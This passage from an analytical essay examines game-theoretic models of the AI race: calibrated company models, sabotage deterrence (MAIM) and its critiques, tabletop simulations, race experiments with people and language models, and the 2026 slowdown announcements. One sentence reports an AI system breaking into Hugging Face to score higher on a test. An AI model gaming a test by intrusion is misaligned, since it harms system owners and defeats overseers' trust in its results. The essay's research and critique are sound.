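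Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when firms hide new systems for a while before deploying them. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only up to a maximum delay. With g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9 but only 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. If the unit is a year, those delays are about seven months and one month. So the model supports greater transparency over a range of values, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether a six-month delay is acceptable.

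Assumptions that aren't numerical can matter as much as parameter values. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. If the risk is high and firms can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first.

### A calibrated race among three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives values to every parameter in its model. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A larger share gets the company through the period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time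 for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

Four of the inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The table lists Gan's main inputs and their sources.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
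| Risk under a strict safety regime | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Number of leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Share spent on capabilities at full speed | 50% | Assumption |
| Share spent on safety | 5% | Assumption |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumption |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumption |
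| Effect of a one-year head start | Multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5 | Fitted to the 50% share |
| Speed of safety learning | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% risk |

AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast the takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. So the table contains one group's guesses, Gan's assumptions, and values Gan fitted to them, none of which are measurements. Some of the values could be measured, since companies know how much computing power they have and how they divide it. Gan labels the inputs clearly and describes the result as a scenario rather than an estimate.

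The danger is harder to measure. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) lists the data that another model would need. Analysts could look up the market value of AI companies, but they would have to rely on surveys and imagined scenarios for much of the rest. According to the paper, there is "no canonical metric" for the damage.

Gan compares the race with two alternatives.

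| | Share spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain why companies race, Gan calculates how much danger one more month of delay would remove. At the racing speed, it would remove 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates). Under a common rule, the companies would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.25 points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing company's minimum is 0.5 points higher because the company ignores the losses that its haste imposes on the other two, and another 7.5 points higher because of the contest for the prize. The contest therefore accounts for about 94 percent of the difference.

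Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines this percentage. Gan assumed that companies spend 50 percent on capabilities, calculated that a month of delay is then worth 8.3 points, and set the strength of the contest to account for whatever the other motives did not.

Gan also calculates how much of the risk each motive explains, but the answer depends on which one is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If companies first take account of the losses they impose on one another, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes 39 percent of the same gap. The average of the contest's two shares is 65 percent.

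The assumed risk at full speed matters even more. The next table shows how much of the gap the contest explains when Gan removes the contest first and recalibrates the model each time.

| Assumed risk at full speed | Share of the gap due to the contest |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 15% | 35% |
| About 12% | 0% |

The calibration fails if the risk in a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 percent, because companies would then want to use more than half their computing power on capabilities even without a contest, and the contest isn't needed to explain why they do. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable, but a reader who thinks it is only 10 percent can't use this calibration to attribute the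 race to commercial rivalry. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

The 40 percent figure determines how quickly the companies in the model learn to make AI safe. Without such learning, delay would increase the risk, because the companies would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. AI Futures Project gave 40 percent as its guess for a regime in which outside experts assess each company's risk and the government caps it, but Gan applied it to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. If the right figure for that pause were 50 percent, the calibration would fail again.

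Other conclusions depend on how Gan built the model rather than on its parameter values. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because in the model audits don't change what a company gains by going faster, whatever the level of risk. In reality, the accord could still slow the race, for example if companies had to wait for auditors before training their next system.

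Leaving out a player can reverse a policy's predicted effect, and varying every parameter of a one-country model would not reveal this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, considers a ceiling on risk for the leading country's developers and a requirement that they use only older models for AI research. If the country in second place is left out of the model, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the requirement lowers it to 68 percent. If that country is included and keeps racing, then in one version of the model the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the requirement raises it to 87 percent.

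### Reporting regions instead of points

One remedy is to show which parameter values lead to which game and let readers judge which values are realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does this for two states that choose between racing and pausing. Its maps have the frontrunner's lead on one axis and the harm from losing control of AI, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely, on the other. The maps have four regions: both states race in the first, both pause in the second, either outcome is stable in the third, and the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races in the fourth.

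But drawing a map still requires choosing values for the parameters that are not on its axes. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The table shows the results of their formulas for different values of that chance, given two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race and an uncertainty parameter of 0.1.

| Risk if the racing state wins | Both race if the cost is below | Either outcome is stable | Both pause if the cost is above |
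|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 to 21 | 21 |

At a cost of 2, the states race if the risk is 5 percent but can settle on a pause if it is 15 percent. At a cost of 7, both pause if the risk is 5 percent, but a race and a pause are both stable if it is 15 percent. Greater risk can make a pause less certain because, in this model, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed, so a state that pauses while the other races loses more.

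Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. They report median estimates of about 5 percent for human extinction, and an older survey's estimate of 31 percent for a bad or extremely bad outcome. Respondents to those surveys estimated how likely AI is to turn out badly overall, whereas the model requires the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing carries no risk.

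Maps like these still represent uncertainty better than a single forecast does. If the plausible values all fall in one region, the model's result is clear. If they fall on both sides of a boundary, as they do for the RAND game, an adviser knows which quantity to investigate. The area of a region does not measure its probability, though, because the modeler chose the scale of the axes.

### Asking the people who decide

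Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that they perceive more danger than before. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, and government actions such as the 2023 summit at which 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. None of this shows how much risk American or Chinese leaders would accept.

In the game with W and D, researchers could find an official's threshold, W / (W + |D|), by asking one question: what is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept in order to win, if the alternative were that nobody built the technology? The official wouldn't have to put a number on either outcome. Someone who would accept up to 5 percent is treating a catastrophe as 19 times as bad as winning is good.

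Officials might not answer honestly, because they want to look responsible to voters and determined to rivals. Confidential interviews would reduce the first motive more than the second. Researchers would also need answers from both countries, and should not average them. Suppose both governments use a ratio of nine, which gives each a threshold of 10 percent, but one thinks the risk is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. The first government builds regardless of what its rival does, and the second then builds too, even though the average estimate of 12.5 percent suggests a coordination game.

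AI Futures Project proposes that regulators judge the risk a company poses by taking a weighted average of estimates from outside assessors with access to the company's systems. This might improve estimates of the danger, but it wouldn't show what governments believe or how much they want to win.

Experiments can't supply these values either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has players run companies in a simulated AI race and sets the maximum risk at one of three levels. Such a game can show how people respond to a given risk, but not how large the real risk is or how a president would weigh it.

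### Setting values on one case and testing them on another

A modeler can also choose the values using one case, write them down, and test how well they predict another. Gan's model would suit this test. At the fitted value, a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Researchers could estimate that value from how often a company with a year's lead came to dominate older technology markets, instead of fitting it to an assumed research share. They could then check whether the model predicts how much computing power AI companies actually devote to capabilities.

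Halving the effect of a head start lowers the predicted share from 50 to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 95 percent, the model's maximum. A wrong model would therefore probably fail the test, but a correct one could also fail if researchers measured the head start badly. They would need to report the range of predictions consistent with their measurement error. If that range ran from 8 to 95 percent, almost any result would fit.

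Race models for states are harder to test this way because the harm from a battleship can't be used to estimate the harm from a germ weapon. Researchers can instead carry over a rule for scoring danger from officials' private statements. They could develop the rule on the records of the atomic bomb, then apply it unchanged to biological weapons before looking at how fast each country moved. The scores would only rank the dangers, but that is enough to test the RAND game's comparative statics.

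## Whether findings from past cases carry over to AI

A race model could pass every test on past weapons programs and still be wrong about AI, because AI may not meet the model's scope conditions, meaning the circumstances in which it should apply. The repeated RAND game, for example, depends on each country quickly noticing when the other speeds up. Foreigners could count battleships in shipyards, but a better way to train an AI system may leave no visible trace. Even a perfect fit with the naval treaties would therefore be weak evidence about AI until someone checked what the United States and China can see of each other's progress.

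### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known attempt to carry a lesson over from nuclear history, has this problem. It argues that the threat of sabotage can stop either superpower from trying to dominate the other with AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a country that seeks a decisive lead can expect its rival to disable the project first. The rival could start with spying and covert tampering, escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

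MAIM is a verbal argument rather than a solved game, but it rests on assumptions that researchers can check:

- Governments believe that a rival with vastly better AI would threaten their survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it.
- They can tell when a rival's project is becoming dangerous, and can distinguish it from ordinary commercial AI.
- They can disable the project, and the rival can't protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long.
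- Each side knows that the other is ready to attack.
- A government that expects sabotage will hold back rather than press on.
- Whoever controls large numbers of AI chips responds rationally to threats.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the second assumption. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, that many laboratories are hard to watch at once, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its work.

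Even fairly good spies would raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a dangerous project, and that spies would detect such a project 80 percent of the time but would also raise the alarm over 10 percent of harmless projects. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be correct. The missile gap suggests that this kind of error can last for years.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage would stop an AI project for long. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

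Recovery matters because of another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values a decisive lead at 100 and giving up at 0, and its project survives sabotage with probability *s*. If successful sabotage destroys only the project, the government also ends up with 0, so going ahead is better whenever *s* is above zero. To deter a government that puts *s* at 20 percent, the rival has to threaten an extra loss of 25, because 0.2 × 100 equals 0.8 × 25. If *s* is 50 percent, the extra loss has to be 100. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on threats to non-AI targets, which carry a much greater risk of war.

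In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that continues its project despite the threat of sabotage. Protecting the project would take money and time, which would slow that government down, and MAIM only has to provide some years in which to build something more stable. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that the expectation of sabotage would deter a government from trying.

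The red line, the act that would trigger sabotage, is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that companies automate their research gradually, so rivals may be unable to tell when someone has crossed the line, and that by the time research is fully automated it may be too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example may not carry over to AI, because rivals may never have wanted to attack the grid in peacetime, whereas governments and companies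 very much want better AI.

Finally, private companies build most advanced AI. MIRI suggests that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that interfering would ruin the country's chance of winning. A threat that would sway a government might then have no effect on the companies' work. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss this point, although it is one of the clearest differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which governments built and controlled.

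### Are preventive attacks a better comparison?

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that critics have wrongly judged MAIM by the standard of MAD. MAIM depends on acting before a rival finishes its project, rather than on retaliating after an attack as MAD does. The two writers say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid, and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

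If so, the long peace between nuclear powers is no evidence for MAIM, and the relevant cases are attacks on nuclear programs. The most closely studied is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the attack achieved much less than people usually assume, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for a 2011 study, found that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the attack and started a secret one afterwards. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also made Saddam Hussein much more determined, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

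Other attacks worked better. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear programs since the Second World War and concluded in 2011 that some had delayed the target, but that the conditions behind those successes would be hard to reproduce. In an earlier study, they found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking a country's nuclear program if they had fought that country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if their interests diverged. This supports MAIM's first assumption, since governments seem to act against programs that frighten them.

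The table compares the three situations.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Attacks on nuclear programs | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Signs of progress | Signs of progress |
| Can the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Yes | Not in Iraq or Syria | Yes |
| Can the target recover? | Hardly | Over years | Perhaps within weeks |
| Who runs the program? | Governments | Governments | Mostly companies |

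Preventive attacks are the better comparison because the trigger is the same, but the targets were much weaker than the United States or China. A closer match is the attack on China's nuclear program that the United States seriously considered in the early 1960s. It sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963 but never attacked, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. That case counts against the claim that great powers will act to stop a rival from gaining a decisive weapon. A defender of the claim could answer that a few Chinese bombs were no threat to American survival, or that sabotage by computer is cheaper and easier to deny than an air strike. American records of the decision could help test the second reply. A covert method might have changed officials' minds if they held back mainly because they feared a war, but not if they doubted that an attack would stop China for long.

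Studies of attacks also leave out the programs that governments never started because they expected an attack. If MAIM works as intended, there would likewise be no attack to study. Iraq's response to the Osirak attack is still a warning, because MAIM's stability depends on rivals becoming more open to inspection under threat, and Iraq became more secretive.

### Acting out an AI race

Because no past case closely matches AI, some researchers ask people to act out the future instead. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from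 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

They report twelve recurring patterns. Companies nearly always raced when research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves, and they competed with governments for researchers, data and computing power. Players formed blocs by nationality, spied on each other constantly, and often reached the most advanced level of AI at about the same time. Governments reacted slowly, American elections disrupted long-term plans, and American companies argued with their government over autonomous weapons. Conflict over Taiwan was common but seldom decisive, and cutting off chip supplies slowed progress without stopping it. Cooperation was difficult and usually came about when governments took control of companies or partnered with them. In the few games with an agreement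 to slow down or develop the technology jointly, players often defected.

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues expect under MAIM. But the prospect of an attack hadn't deterred the leader from going ahead. MIRI's essay reports something similar from other exercises, in which each side's sabotage slowed the other but never halted it.

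No team ever delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered nearly every team that released it the choice to wait. Many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk, so it seems optimistic to expect more patience from a government under pressure. But a player who releases an unsafe system loses only a game, and the session is about to end.

The patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report are limited evidence because they come from facilitators' memories of the games. Three facilitators, who had also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, each wrote down what they remembered. They then sorted their notes into groups in a discussion led by a fourth author. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also been comparing experiences for years, so their memories weren't independent. Words such as "often" and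 "usually" are mostly not based on counts.

Some patterns also come from the game's rules. The designers set the game up for companies to get ahead unless governments acted early, so governments' slowness is partly an assumption. When players signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each of them whether they wanted to cheat, which may have given some players the idea. The participants were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and many found it hard to play Chinese officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

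In Green's experiments, role-players predicted real conflicts better than game theorists did, but Green could compare their decisions with what had happened, and nobody can do that for a game about AI. A game like this is useful for finding moves that a two-choice model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's system on the last turn, but it can't show how often a real government would make them.

### A race game played by people and by language models

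Laboratory experiments give up realism for control. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. Each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they were tied. A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

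Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, and that people with a greater taste for risk would play unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. In their fullest analysis, a player who was level and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe if the opponent had played unsafe. Being ahead seemed to make people more careful, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

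The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the payoffs made a small edge worth having at every level of risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe get 59 each. A player who switches to unsafe once, against an opponent who always plays safe, wins the whole prize and has an expected payoff of about 99 even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

The larger problem with using the experiment to test race models is that a setback harmed only the winner, while the loser kept what it had earned. In the games of Abraham and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues, the harm falls on everybody, so the experiment leaves out the reason rivals might want to restrain each other. It does support the narrower point that people respond to what a rival has just done, as they would in a repeated game.

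*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models in the same race and compares 420 model players, 60 for each of seven models, with 340 people. The table shows how often each played unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% |
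| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A researcher who had tested only GPT-5.4-nano might have concluded that language models behave like people. The averages hide a difference in how varied the play was. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven types. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. A simulation that used one model for every government would therefore tend to repeat a few courses of events, and its results would look more certain than they are.

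Instructions also strongly affected the models' behavior. Among the models tested with a full range of personas, switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. A researcher who tells a model to act as a ruthless president is therefore mostly measuring the effect of that instruction.

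It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. More capable models would probably do better. Even a model that understood the game perfectly would not reveal what Chinese or American leaders want, because the researchers supply the payoffs. These experiments would be more directly relevant if governments relied on such models for advice, since the models' tendencies could then affect real decisions.

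### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Real events avoid some of these problems, and on several occasions in 2026 AI companies talked about slowing down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause development. In July employees of leading companies signed the petition described in the first section. An AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a test, and Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

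*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

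A real, voluntary delay looks like evidence against a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it has several possible explanations. The companies deal with each other repeatedly, so the one-shot game may be the wrong version. Anthropic may also gain from better security because the theft of its model would hurt Anthropic first. In that case, the delay is ordinary self-interest and provides little evidence about shared danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-seeking firms can also slow down without a formal agreement if the hazard is high enough.

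The delay may also be mainly for show. When Anthropic made its earlier proposal, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Critics of the July petition accused the signers of virtue signaling and of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Anthropic could afford a gesture in November, since it had just raised $81 billion by selling shares (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). However, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. If they would otherwise have been making the models more capable, Anthropic is giving up some of that progress, and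 a company that cared only about its image could have announced the delay without moving them.

The delay fits all of these explanations fairly well, so the companies' next moves are more informative. The table shows what each simple explanation predicts for the first half of 2027.

| Explanation | Anthropic | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Supports rules that bind everyone, but won't extend the delay even with proof that rivals have slowed | Use the six weeks to catch up, and slow down only if someone penalizes speed |
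| Coordination game | Extends or repeats the delay if it has proof that rivals are slowing, and abandons it if they speed up | Slow down once they can verify that others have |
| Public relations | Makes no lasting change in the staff and computing power it devotes to capabilities, and avoids outside checks | Make similar announcements with as little behind them |

Amodei's proposals don't clearly support one row over the others. He wants the government to require outside testing and to block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would want binding rules, but so would a company seeking an advantage over competitors. His proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies counts somewhat against the public-relations explanation if Anthropic accepts them before a law requires it to.

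Some descriptions of the problem support the coordination explanation. According to Fudan University's summary of one proposal for a pause, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and verify that the others had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions. These statements show that some people in the field think assurance would help, but not that companies would slow down if they had it.

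The most useful test may never take place, because it requires one company to prove to the others that it has slowed. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and forecasters estimate the chance that a named rival will delay a major training run by at least a month, and let outsiders confirm the delay, by the end of June 2027. They put the chance at 20 percent under the coordination game and 2 percent under each of the other two explanations. If the rival does this, the probability of the coordination game rises from 33 to 83 percent, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to 29 percent, because companies in a coordination game can easily stay stuck racing each other.

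None of this would test a model of two governments. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He may therefore think that rules could slow the race among American companies but not the wider race with China. Evidence that American companies coordinate would not show whether the American and Chinese governments would do so.

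Researchers should record such predictions before the events, or supporters of each explanation will change it afterwards to fit what happened. A supporter of the coordination game can say that rivals ignored the delay because they lacked proof, and a supporter of the prisoner's dilemma can say that rivals matched it because they feared regulation. Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their predictions, so readers can tell which patterns they found later and trust those less.

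A useful record would list the companies, the dates, how a slowdown is measured, and how likely the result is under each explanation. It would also name who decides whether a delay was real, since companies control most of the evidence. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, so only a few weeks remain to write down how likely that is under each explanation.
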